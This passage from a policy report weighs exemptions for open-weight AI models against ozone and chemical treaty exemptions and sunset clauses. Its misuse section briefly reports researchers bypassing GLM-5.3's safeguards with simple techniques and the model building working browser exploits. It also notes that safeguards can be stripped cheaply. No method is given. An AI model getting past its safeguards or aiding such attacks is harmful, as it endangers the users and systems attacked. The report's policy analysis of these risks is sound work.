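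Supporters can reply that anyone may test an open model without the developer's permission. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and by the end of October a US government centre, Anthropic and Epoch AI had all published tests of its cyber abilities. Independent tests are probably better evidence of what a model can do than the developer's paperwork. However, these tests came after the release, too late to keep the model off the internet, though people could still learn about its risks from them. Public inspection is therefore a good reason to waive some documents, but not to waive testing before release.

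### Competition and the price of AI

Open models also put pressure on prices. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In an open letter in July 2026, 25 technology companies argued that American leadership in AI depends on an open-model ecosystem (Prior, 2026, *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*).

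The main objection is that companies often publish weights because it pays, so they may not need an exemption to encourage them. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, and stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own computers. A company with that much demand can afford to write technical documentation.

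Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". He presumably worries that no developer could earn enough to pay for the next model. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

Customers do benefit from lower prices whatever the developer's motive, but that doesn't show that the exemption causes the lower prices. The EU exemption saves a large developer very little compared with the cost of training, so it probably has little effect on competition. The American exemption could have a larger effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models by 64 days when Moonshot published its weights. If government tests delayed a closed model by the full 30 days, an exempt competitor would make up almost half of a gap that size.

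### Research without the developer's permission

Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to a particular task and study its safety, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mozilla's examples are a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves using a phone without a signal.

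A critic could answer that researchers can access a closed model through its developer, which keeps the safeguards in place and can cut off anyone who misuses it.

But a developer can also cut off everyone else. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. A laboratory that depended on either model would have had to stop work, while one using downloaded weights could have continued.

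This is a strong reason to keep open models available, but much of the benefit comes from models far less capable than the leading ones. A model small enough to run on a phone would almost certainly keep its exemption under the EU rules. Research access conflicts with safety mainly when a study needs one of the most capable models, as some safety research does.

### Who would be responsible for an open model

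The last argument for exemption is that an open project may have no central operator. Volunteers may have written it together, and after release nobody controls how others use it.

Companies publish most of the leading open models. The European Commission treats a developer as the provider even when it uploads its model to someone else's website, and usually treats the coordinator of a joint project as the provider. Regulators can therefore normally find someone to hold responsible for the original release.

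The argument is stronger for modified versions. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. Someone who removed the model's safeguards with 10<sup>21</sup> operations would use one ten-thousandth of that amount and would have none of a provider's duties. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

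Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would still struggle to find an anonymous person who shares a modified copy. It makes more sense to have the original developer test, before publishing the weights, how easily others can remove the safeguards. The developer's lack of control after release is therefore a reason to move its duties earlier rather than exempt it from them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

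The gap between open and closed models gives governments and companies some warning of what will soon be available to anyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index of AI tests. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

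These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap with the best private models is probably larger. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. The analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025.

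Open models are further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general ability, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. *Open-weight models* dates that finding to 16 October 2026. AISI estimated in July that the cyber gap was 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. It later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

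### Evidence of misuse

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but other researchers have also found that the model has serious cyberattack abilities. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users.

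Real attacks also provide evidence. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide illicit access to AI models that run on a company's own servers.

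The NCSC's finding is good evidence that attackers use open models, but it doesn't show how many attacks depend on them, because the NCSC named open models and resellers together. If open models became harder to get, some attackers would probably turn to the resellers. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses.

### Chemical banks

The closest chemical parallel to published weights is a "bank", the ozone experts' term for chemicals already inside equipment. Old refrigerators and building insulation contain CFCs, and fire extinguishers contain halons, a related group of chemicals. Developed countries stopped making halons for most uses in 1994 and CFCs in 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010. But the Montreal Protocol limits production and trade, so it did not require owners to give up equipment they already had.

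Banks leak slowly when equipment ages, breaks or is scrapped. If 4 percent of a bank escapes each year, half of it remains after 17 years and about a fifth after 40. In 2020 the atmospheric scientist Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated that emissions from the remaining CFC banks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. Unlike feedstock leaks, these emissions would continue after production stopped.

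Governments can still shrink a chemical bank. It has been illegal in the United States since 1992 to knowingly vent CFC refrigerants during repair or disposal, and technicians can recover and destroy the gas. Aircraft that still need halon use recovered supplies, which avoids new production.

Regulators have weaker tools for controlling published weights. They can ask download sites to remove a model and cloud companies to stop running it. This would inconvenience casual users but would not affect copies on people's own computers.

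### A model released one month before an exemption ends

The release dates of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro show how much the timing matters. Moonshot offered the model on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Suppose an exemption from safety testing had applied to the model and ended on 4 December. The third column uses Raschka's measure, which implies that a closed model first matched Kimi's score on 1 September.

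| Date | Event | Days behind closed models | What a regulator could do about this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot offers the model on its servers | 52 | Order Moonshot to withdraw it or improve its safeguards |
| 4 November 2026 | Moonshot publishes the weights | 64 | Ask websites to remove them |
| 4 December 2026 | The imagined exemption ends | 94 | Ask websites to remove them |
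| 4 December 2027 | Downloaded copies still work | 459 | Ask websites to remove them |

If 10,000 people had downloaded the weights in that month, they could all keep using and copying them after the exemption ended. If the exemption had ended on 3 November instead, Moonshot would have had to test the model before publishing it. A month's delay in closing a halon factory adds only a month's production to the halon bank, but a month's delay in ending this exemption would determine whether the rule covered the model at all.

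Announcing an end date for an exemption also gives developers a reason to release models before the new rule applies. Legislators could prevent this rush by applying the new duties to every model released after the day they propose the change, even if penalties start later. The EU's 2026 amendment instead let high-risk systems launched during the postponement keep their exemption.

### Where the parallel with chemicals fails

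Published weights are in one respect worse than a chemical bank. Each tonne in a bank can escape only once, so total emissions can never exceed the amount in the bank. But a single copy of a model can assist any number of attacks, and any number of new copies can be made from it at almost no cost.

An old model tends to become less dangerous as newer ones appear, whereas a CFC molecule released in 2040 will do about as much damage as one released today. Software makers can use stronger models to fix the flaws that an older one could find. But many organizations are slow to install fixes, and an outdated model could still exploit the kind of familiar weaknesses described in the NCSC's report. Attackers can also improve an old model with further training or better software around it.

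Defenders can use open models too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. They report that trusted organizations used an earlier closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Open models offer similar help to defenders who haven't been given access to a closed one. But defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can, according to NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. One likely reason is that defenders must avoid breaking the systems they protect. Chemical banks also have benefits, since halon in an aircraft's extinguisher can save lives.

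These differences make it hard to say whether a stock of old models is more or less dangerous than a stock of old chemicals. The answer probably depends on the type of harm. Software makers can fix a browser flaw within weeks, but there is no quick way to protect people from a new pathogen.

Because developers can't recall published weights, an expiry date on an open-weight exemption protects the public less than one on other exemptions. For the most capable models, a waiting period before publishing the weights would be more useful. Moonshot already waited 12 days between offering Kimi K3.1 Pro on its servers and publishing the weights. If it had been required to wait 60 days, outsiders could have tested the model while the company could still withdraw it. But Kimi would then have been 112 days behind closed models at publication instead of 64, which would have weakened the competition that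 supporters of open models value.

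## Methyl bromide and inhalers: exemptions that ended and one that did not

Methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting gas that kills pests in soil and cargo, has two exemptions under the Montreal Protocol. Each treatment uses up the gas, so emissions fall soon after supply does, whereas published model weights and the halon in old fire extinguishers stay available after an exemption ends. One exemption covers "critical uses", for which governments approved 16,050 tonnes for 2005, mostly for farming, and 2.85 tonnes for 2025. The other, for quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, still covered about 8,000 tonnes in 2024.

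### How a grower obtained a critical-use exemption

Developed countries had to stop producing and importing methyl bromide in 2005, and developing countries in 2015. Growers who still needed it could seek an exemption, a process that took up to three years in the United States, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. It had five steps:

1. A grower, often through an association, applied to the EPA and explained why substitutes would not work. In the *List of Critical Uses*, the qualifying conditions for California rose nurseries include a moderate to severe infestation of nematodes (microscopic worms) and local limits on the use of a rival fumigant.
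2. The US government reviewed the applications and sent the treaty's secretariat a combined nomination. The one for 2010 covered 15 crops or uses and went out in January 2008, according to EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.
3. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reviewed each request. To qualify, a use had to have no feasible substitute, and losing methyl bromide had to cause a significant market disruption. The panel could recommend the full amount or less, or ask for more information.
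4. The treaty's members approved an amount for one year.
5. The EPA issued a rule that allowed companies to supply that amount.

### How critical uses shrank

The amounts in the table come mainly from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), and the percentages come from the EPA. The worldwide column includes developing countries from 2015 onward, when their phase-out took effect.

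| Year | US critical uses approved, tonnes | Share of US use in 1991 | Critical uses approved worldwide, tonnes | Quarantine and pre-shipment use worldwide, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% | 16,050 | About 10,000 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 16.7% | 5,255 | About 10,000 |
| 2013 | 562 | 2.2% | 611 | About 10,000 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0% | 290 | About 10,000 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0% | 44 | 8,126 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0% | 3.9 | About 8,000 |

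The last American approval was for 235 tonnes in 2016. American approvals from 2005 to 2016 totalled about 41,900 tonnes, 4.4 times the 2005 amount. If they had stayed at the 2005 level, the total would have been about 114,600 tonnes.

The amount fell mainly because the United States requested less each year. The treaty's members approved about 88 percent of what it requested over the whole period, so refusals explain little of the fall. The yearly process probably encouraged smaller requests, because the government had to show again in each nomination that no substitute would work.

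But yearly review did not reduce every use. Canada's approvals stayed at 5.26 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2020, and Australia's fell only from 30.9 tonnes for 2014 to 29.0 tonnes for 2023 before they stopped.

### The fight over the American requests

The 2005 phase-out deadline at first made almost no difference to American supply. In 2003 and 2004, the treaty limited the United States to 30 percent of its 1991 baseline of about 25,500 tonnes. In 2005, American companies produced or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses, again 30 percent of the baseline.

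NRDC, an environmental group that fought the exemptions, reports in *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer* that governments had expected only small exceptions for niche uses. In 2003 the Bush administration asked for exemptions that, according to NRDC, covered more than 60 percent of American use. The EPA gives the request for 2005 as 39 percent of the 1991 baseline. The two figures may be compatible, because American use had fallen considerably since 1991. The approved uses included tobacco seedlings and golf-course turf.

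In 2004 the treaty's members held an extraordinary meeting and set conditions for further exemptions. By February 2006, countries with exemptions had to submit a strategy for ending them and for avoiding any increase in use except in unforeseen circumstances.

NRDC also objected that three American companies held enough methyl bromide to supply growers without any new production. The treaty allows new production only if existing stocks are insufficient. Official figures support much of NRDC's complaint, since American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the total approved for 2005. However, TEAP notes that stocks are private property and that owners may hold some for other countries or exempt uses.

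Other parts of NRDC's account fit the data less well. It puts the American share of all exemptions at about 90 percent in each remaining year of the Bush presidency, but in TEAP's tables the share is 60 percent for 2005 and 81 percent for 2009. NRDC credits the Obama administration with starting the decline, but American approvals had already fallen by more than half between 2005 and 2009, or 18 percent a year. They then fell faster, by about 40 percent a year until 2013.

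### Whether any critical use remains

Ozone Secretariat (2024) put critical use of methyl bromide at under 40 tonnes, but the approvals for that year totalled only 3.9 tonnes, all for Canada. The last approval in the Ozone Secretariat's records, 2.85 tonnes for 2025, went to a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where the provincial government barred the main substitutes because they might contaminate groundwater. In June 2025 Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

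TEAP (2026) received no new nominations and considers the phase-out of critical uses complete. The measured atmospheric concentration of methyl bromide fell as approved uses declined, which broadly supports this conclusion.

Some illegal or unreported use may continue, though. In 2024 TEAP estimated that unreported stocks might total about 1,000 tonnes. Researchers have also detected unexplained emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year in China. If much of this comes from farming, the phase-out is less complete than it appears from the approvals.

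### The quarantine exemption

Quarantine treatment kills officially listed pests that a country wants to keep out or contain, such as the khapra beetle in spices. Pre-shipment treatment, such as the routine fumigation of wheat, takes place within 21 days before export to meet an official requirement, but does not target a quarantine pest.

The treaty sets no limit or end date for either use. In the United States the exemption relies on self-certification, according to EPA's *Quarantine and Preshipment (QPS) Exemption*, so nobody has to convince a panel that substitutes are unsuitable. Governments must report the amounts, a duty they added to the treaty in 1999, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

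These reports show that use stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades, then fell in recent years to roughly 8,000 tonnes in 2024. The United States and India together used about two-fifths of that.

The treaty's experts estimate that available substitutes could replace 30 to 40 percent of quarantine and pre-shipment use. For many pre-shipment treatments, heat, cold, irradiation and several other fumigants work at least as well as methyl bromide. The pre-shipment exemption has therefore continued even though the case for it has weakened. The case for exempting quarantine use is stronger, because TEAP expects many countries to need methyl bromide against particular pests for a long time.

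According to the Ozone Secretariat, ending methyl bromide emissions from the exempt quarantine and pre-shipment treatments would quickly cut the ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere by about 10 percent. People near fumigation sites also breathe the gas. An air monitor near a school in Long Beach, California, recorded an average of 2.1 parts per billion, about twice the safety threshold.

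### Other explanations for the difference

Exporters cannot always choose how to treat their goods. India, for example, requires Uruguayan logs to be fumigated with methyl bromide before shipping. Uruguay's use of the gas reached 142 tonnes in 2022, when these exports grew, and fell to 78 tonnes in 2023, when they declined. Dawson reports in *APHIS' Recent Successes in Reducing Methyl Bromide Use* that American importers and exporters also often rely on the gas to trade safely.

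Importing countries' rules are therefore an obstacle, but governments can change them. Japan has reduced its use of methyl bromide partly by regularly removing pests from its quarantine list. China accepts New Zealand logs treated with phosphine, another fumigant, during the voyage. TEAP estimates that this already replaces some 2,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year. The European Union ended all its own use in 2010, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Written reports from relevant international organizations* (2019).

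Evidence from farming suggests that critical uses did not end simply because they were easier to replace. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *DPR Releases Final Findings from State-Funded Fumigant Alternatives Study* (July 2026) announced that no existing product is a direct substitute for methyl bromide in soil. Soil treatment was the main critical use, yet it ended. Growers managed with combinations of other chemicals, new growing methods or lower performance, although the study's finding suggests that this was not always easy.

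Nursery soil is a more direct test, because governments put the same use under different exemptions. The United States counts soil fumigation for some nursery crops as quarantine. Every other country treated it as an ordinary controlled use and phased it out through the critical-use process. In 2009 TEAP reported that the American quarantine exemption covered up to 1,476 tonnes for nurseries, equal to about a third of the total for all the country's critical uses that year. The amount seems to have fallen since, but TEAP has no accurate figure. The difference between countries is good evidence that the choice of exemption affects how long a use lasts, although American nurseries may face different pests from those abroad.

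Reclassifying farm uses as quarantine could also exaggerate the decline in critical uses, but it cannot explain most of it. Approved critical uses fell by more than 15,000 tonnes between 2005 and 2013, while reported quarantine use stayed near 10,000 tonnes.

Total quarantine use has stayed steady, but use in individual countries has changed a lot. By 2017 Brazil, the EU, Indonesia, Japan and the United States had together cut their use by about 3,500 tonnes, but growth elsewhere had offset this. Developing countries' share of the total rose from 57 percent in 2021 to about 66 percent in 2024. Some of this shift may come from treating the same cargo in a different country. New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024, partly by having ships' cargo fumigated on arrival in India instead.

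A national rule can push fumigation abroad, a shift that a worldwide cap would have limited. So importing countries' rules probably explain why some quarantine use is hard to end, but the lack of a worldwide cap better explains why so much replaceable use has continued.

National rules can reduce emissions without ending the exemption. At the New Zealand port of Tauranga, recapture equipment cut emissions from log treatments by 98 percent, so about 0.8 of the 40 tonnes of gas used escaped. Recapture and tighter safety limits roughly doubled the cost of using methyl bromide in New Zealand, which also made it worthwhile to strip bark from logs instead.

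Supply may soon fall too. The only American producer has said it will stop production at the end of 2026, and the United States and India account for more than three-quarters of world production. But other producers could expand, since the treaty lets them make as much as they can sell for quarantine use.

### How governments phased out CFC inhalers

People with asthma often use a pressurized inhaler that sprays medicine into the lungs. Until the 1990s the propellant was a CFC, and the 1996 ban on CFC production in developed countries took effect before most patients had a CFC-free replacement. The European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998) put world use of CFCs in inhalers at about 10,000 tonnes a year for some 500 million inhalers, or 20 grams each.

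The Montreal Protocol exempted inhalers as an "essential use". According to EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers*, the use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and there had to be no acceptable and feasible alternative. Governments nominated the amounts they needed each year, as they later did for methyl bromide, and the EU submitted a joint request for its members.

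Governments also added conditions that made it progressively harder to keep using CFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) sets out the main ones:

- In 1996 they agreed to make companies that wanted CFCs show that they were developing alternatives and educating doctors and patients about the change.
- In 1997 they required each developed country that sought an exemption to submit a transition strategy by 31 January 1999.
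- In 2000 they decided that a CFC inhaler approved after the end of that year would not count as essential unless it met the original conditions in its own right.
- In 2003 they agreed to refuse CFCs, from late 2005, to any developed country without a plan for ending the domestic use of CFC inhalers containing only salbutamol, the most common asthma reliever. The plan had to give a date for the country's last request.

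The cut-off for new products stopped companies from enlarging the exemption while others were trying to end it. The exemption for leaded aviation fuel has no such cut-off.

The European strategy withdrew CFCs from each type of medicine only when enough acceptable alternatives were available, because a fixed date for every inhaler would have been riskier. Salbutamol had several makers and soon had substitutes, but some less common medicines came from only one or two companies. The strategy also relied on dry-powder inhalers, which need no propellant, as a fallback for many patients, though not for some very young children.

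Phasing out CFC inhalers took longer than officials had hoped. The Commission expected the EU to need none by 2003, and TEAP expected developed countries to need very few CFCs for inhalers by 2005. The last worldwide use was due to end in 2016, according to *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016), an article from APCTT, a United Nations technology centre. The worldwide phase-out took longer partly because developing countries had a later deadline for CFCs. By 2016 more than 98 percent of CFC use in inhalers had already ended, even though use of inhaled medicine had doubled in 20 years.

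Drug companies had a commercial reason to help phase out CFC inhalers. A company that developed a CFC-free inhaler could patent it and gain customers when regulators withdrew the cheaper CFC versions. Producers of unleaded aviation fuel have had no comparable guarantee.

### What the change cost patients

The patents that encouraged companies to switch also made inhalers more expensive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ended sales of cheap generic CFC inhalers of albuterol, the US name for salbutamol, on 31 December 2008. Patients then had to buy brand-name inhalers with an HFC propellant.

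In a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Anupam Jena and colleagues measured the ban's effect using insurance records for more than 140,000 Americans with asthma. Patients' average payment for an albuterol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010. Each extra $10 in cost reduced use by less than one percentage point among both adults and children. The researchers found no significant effect on hospital stays or emergency visits for asthma.

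The study covered people with private insurance, who paid only part of the price. Patients without insurance faced the full increase and may have cut back more, so the results do not show that the change was harmless for everyone.

The extra cost was large for the amount of CFC avoided. If each prescription was for one inhaler, an insured patient in late 2010 paid $7.40 more than in 2004 to avoid about 20 grams of CFCs, or roughly $370,000 a tonne. This excludes insurers' extra costs, and the ban may not have caused all of the price increase. Much of the extra money probably went to patent holders rather than to higher production costs.

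Regulators could have reduced the cost by waiting for generic competition, but that would have extended the exemption by more than a decade, because the FDA did not approve the first generic HFC albuterol inhaler until 2020. A subsidy for uninsured patients would have protected those most at risk without that delay.

The replacement propellants, HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases. At least ten companies are developing inhalers with less harmful propellants, and the first has gone on sale in the United Kingdom. TEAP warns that small manufacturers in poorer countries may struggle to afford the technology or obtain licences for it. Some may have to merge with larger companies or work with them to keep supplying affordable inhalers.

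## Sunset clauses and their record

Farmers needed new approval every year to keep using methyl bromide and eventually lost their exemptions, while quarantine users kept theirs without needing approval. A sunset clause is meant to make an exemption end by default, but clauses that look alike can work very differently when officials miss a deadline or legislators disagree.

### Six designs

| Design | How it works | What happens if nobody acts |
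|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | The exemption ends on a named day, with no procedure for extending it | The exemption ends |
| Renewable term | The exemption ends on a named day unless users win another term | The exemption ends |
| Shrinking cap | The exempt amount falls on a schedule set in advance | The amount keeps falling |
| End triggered by an event | The exemption ends when something happens, such as the rebuilding of a plant | The exemption continues until the event |
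| Duty to review | Officials must re-examine the exemption by a set date | The exemption continues |
| Expiry of the whole rule | The rule itself ends on a named day | Everyone becomes exempt |

Legislators can combine these designs. For example, American airports' duty to supply leaded fuel ends on a fixed date or when a qualifying substitute goes on sale, whichever comes first.

None of the exemptions examined here had a true shrinking cap. Critical uses of methyl bromide shrank without one, mainly because governments asked for less. A cap that fell by 10 percent a year would halve the exempt amount in under seven years without any new decision.

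### Five-year exemptions for persistent pollutants

The Stockholm Convention, in force since May 2004, bans or restricts chemicals that last for years, travel long distances and build up in living tissue. When its members ban a chemical, they can allow "specific exemptions" for particular uses, and each country must register for the ones it wants. A registration normally expires five years after the ban takes effect.

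Members of the Stockholm Convention can extend a country's registration for an exemption by up to five years. The *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* requires the country to submit a written justification at least 12 months before the last conference ahead of the expiry date. The secretariat sends it to all members and observers for comment. When the last registration for a use ends, countries can no longer register for that exemption.

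The first exemptions under the Stockholm Convention ended on schedule in May 2009. They covered old pesticides such as chlordane, which China was using at 400 to 500 tons a year, mostly against termites in houses. The exemption for HBCD, a flame retardant in building insulation, covered larger quantities. In the convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions*, the European Union reports using 13,000 tons a year, and several countries say they had no suitable alternative. All seven registrations for the HBCD exemption ended between 2017 and 2021, and HBCD is no longer listed among the available exemptions.

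According to the Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*, only South Korea has used the convention's process for extending exemptions. Its request covered firefighting foams containing PFOA and PFOS, two PFAS chemicals. In 2025 the other members gave it four more years, until June 2030.

This impressive record overstates the treaty's success. When a registration expires, the legal permission ends, but a factory may still be using the chemical. A country can also avoid a new ban by notifying the United Nations within a year that it does not accept the ban. Some uses qualify under looser provisions. For example, InforMEA records that India got permission to make DDT as an ingredient for another pesticide until May 2024 simply by notifying the secretariat.

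Members have also started granting much longer exemptions at the outset. The Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions* lists some replacement parts that may contain the plastic additive UV-328 until 2044. In 2025 members banned a group of chlorinated paraffins but allowed some military coatings to contain them until 2041. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, members added two of the defence exemptions without review by the treaty's expert committee and will not hear its recommendation until 2031. A country with a 16-year exemption does not need to request an extension, so countries probably now seek some of their extra time in the original negotiation rather than at renewal.

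### Open-ended exemptions under the same treaty

The treaty also allows "acceptable purposes", which have no expiry date. Only DDT and PFOS have them, and members must periodically review whether each chemical is still needed.

The Stockholm Convention's *Acceptable Purposes* shows that PFOS originally had eight such purposes, including aviation hydraulic fluid, semiconductor manufacturing and firefighting foam. The first review, in 2015, kept them all. The second, in 2019, kept only a bait for leaf-cutting ants. It turned two others, metal plating and firefighting foam, into specific exemptions with an expiry date, and dropped the remaining five. The third, in 2023, mostly encouraged countries to research and use alternatives, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Evaluation of the continued need for PFOS, its salts and PFOSF*. The next review is due in 2027.

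A duty to review can therefore end open-ended exemptions, though for PFOS it took ten years from the original decision in 2009. The five-year exemptions for PFOS in carpets, clothing, paper and several other products had ended by 2015. Both kinds of exemption covered the same chemical under the same treaty, but they may not be directly comparable, because negotiators presumably gave open-ended exemptions to the uses that were hardest to replace.

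DDT, which some countries spray indoors against malaria mosquitoes, has kept its exemption since 2004. At the 2025 conference, many countries, particularly in Africa, said they still lacked alternatives. The members agreed that DDT was still needed "only in a few specific settings" and will review it again in 2027. The original reason for the exemption still holds in some places, so the exemption has not clearly outlasted it.

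### An exemption added after the ban

Members agreed in 2023 to ban UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight. The expert committee had understood that aircraft manufacturers would switch to alternatives before the ban took effect. But many countries were still waiting for aircraft that contained UV-328, and several had rejected the ban. Ethiopia proposed a new exemption for aircraft tape, adhesives and coatings.

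IPEN (2025), a network of campaign groups, objected that reopening a ban to add an exemption was unprecedented and would set a dangerous example. Some delegates feared that companies would stay out of the expert review and ask for exemptions afterwards. The European Commission thought the EU should support the exemption but keep it as short as possible.

The members approved the exemption in May 2025, the first time they had reopened a ban in this way, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Countries that use it must report each year on quantities, as far as feasible, and on progress towards ending the use. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) allows use but not production, and sets a final expiry date at the end of 2030. The UN sent the amendment to members on 9 October 2025, and it took effect a year later for those that did not reject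 it, so the exemption will last a little over four years.

The terms are strict and the amounts are small. The members "strongly" urged each other not to add exemptions this way again, but that does not bind them. If another industry succeeds with the same request, companies will have less reason to disclose their needs before a ban.

### When a pending application keeps an exemption alive

The EU's RoHS directive restricts ten hazardous substances in electrical and electronic equipment. Exemptions last up to five years for most products and seven for medical devices and monitoring instruments, and companies must apply for renewal at least 18 months before expiry. Under *Directive 2011/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), once a company has applied, the exemption stays valid until the Commission decides. If the Commission refuses, the exemption ends 12 to 18 months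 later.

Once someone applies, an exemption that would have ended by default continues unless the Commission acts.

The largest exemption is probably the one for solder that contains at least 85 percent lead and melts only at high temperatures. It covers thousands of tonnes of lead a year. Companies applied for renewal in January 2020, and the exemption was due to expire for most products on 21 July 2021. The Commission did not decide until 8 September 2025, almost 68 months after the first application and more than four years after the expiry date.

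In *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../… of 8.9.2025 amending Directive 2011/65/EU* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that companies sometimes relied on the exemption without any technical need. Experts from the member states complained that applicants had supplied too little evidence. The Commission renewed the exemption anyway, because most uses still had no reliable substitute, but split it into seven narrower categories with short terms. A 2016 assessment had already proposed a similar split.

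The solder decision was unusually slow. The European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure* gives the normal time as 18 to 24 months. But the Commission also took until 2025 to decide on exemptions for lead in certain electronic components, after receiving the first requests in December 2019.

The 2011 directive required the Commission to decide at least six months before an exemption expired, unless specific circumstances justified a different deadline. This gave the Commission about 12 months to decide on an application filed on the last permitted day. In 2017, legislators deleted the deadline and instead required the Commission to give each applicant a timetable.

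The rule on pending applications protects manufacturers from the Commission's delays, which is fair when they have applied on time, but it also rewards weak applications. If a company with no real case applies 18 months before expiry and the Commission refuses after 24 months, the company gets six extra months while it waits and 12 to 18 more after the refusal. If the refusal took 68 months, the company would get more than five extra years in total.

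Delay can also postpone the next review. *Factsheet exemption processes in RoHS and ELV* (2024), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, notes that the new term has sometimes started on the date of a late decision. If a five-year exemption overruns by four years and then gets five more, it lasts 14 years with only one renewal.

### When the rule expires instead of the exemption

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might steal dangerous chemicals or attack the plants that held them. In 2006 Congress authorized what became the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). About 3,200 high-risk sites eventually had to follow approved security plans and check whether people with access had terrorist ties.

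Congress gave the programme only temporary authority and extended it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the authority expired on 28 July. The government could no longer enforce the security plans, inspect sites under the programme or screen workers for them. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the authority.

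CFATS had always exempted some sites, including public water systems and certain military facilities. The lapse in effect exempted every other site too. If the sunset had applied only to the exemptions, a deadlock in the Senate would have brought more sites under the rule.

A sunset on a whole rule can still be useful, because it may win over legislators who would reject a permanent rule. It also forces them to consider whether the rule works. But the rule's supporters must pass a new law to keep it, and the CFATS vote shows that even near-unanimous support in one chamber may not be enough.

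### Research on sunset laws

American states have the longest experience with general sunset laws. Colorado passed the first in 1976, requiring legislators to renew certain agencies periodically or let them close. By 1981, 35 other states had passed sunset laws. By 1990, about a dozen had repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much time.

Provisions that are repeatedly renewed can also become permanent. In 1981, Congress created a research tax credit that was due to expire in 1985, then extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. The laboratory exemption in the ozone treaty became permanent in much the same way. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in March 2020 after several extensions.

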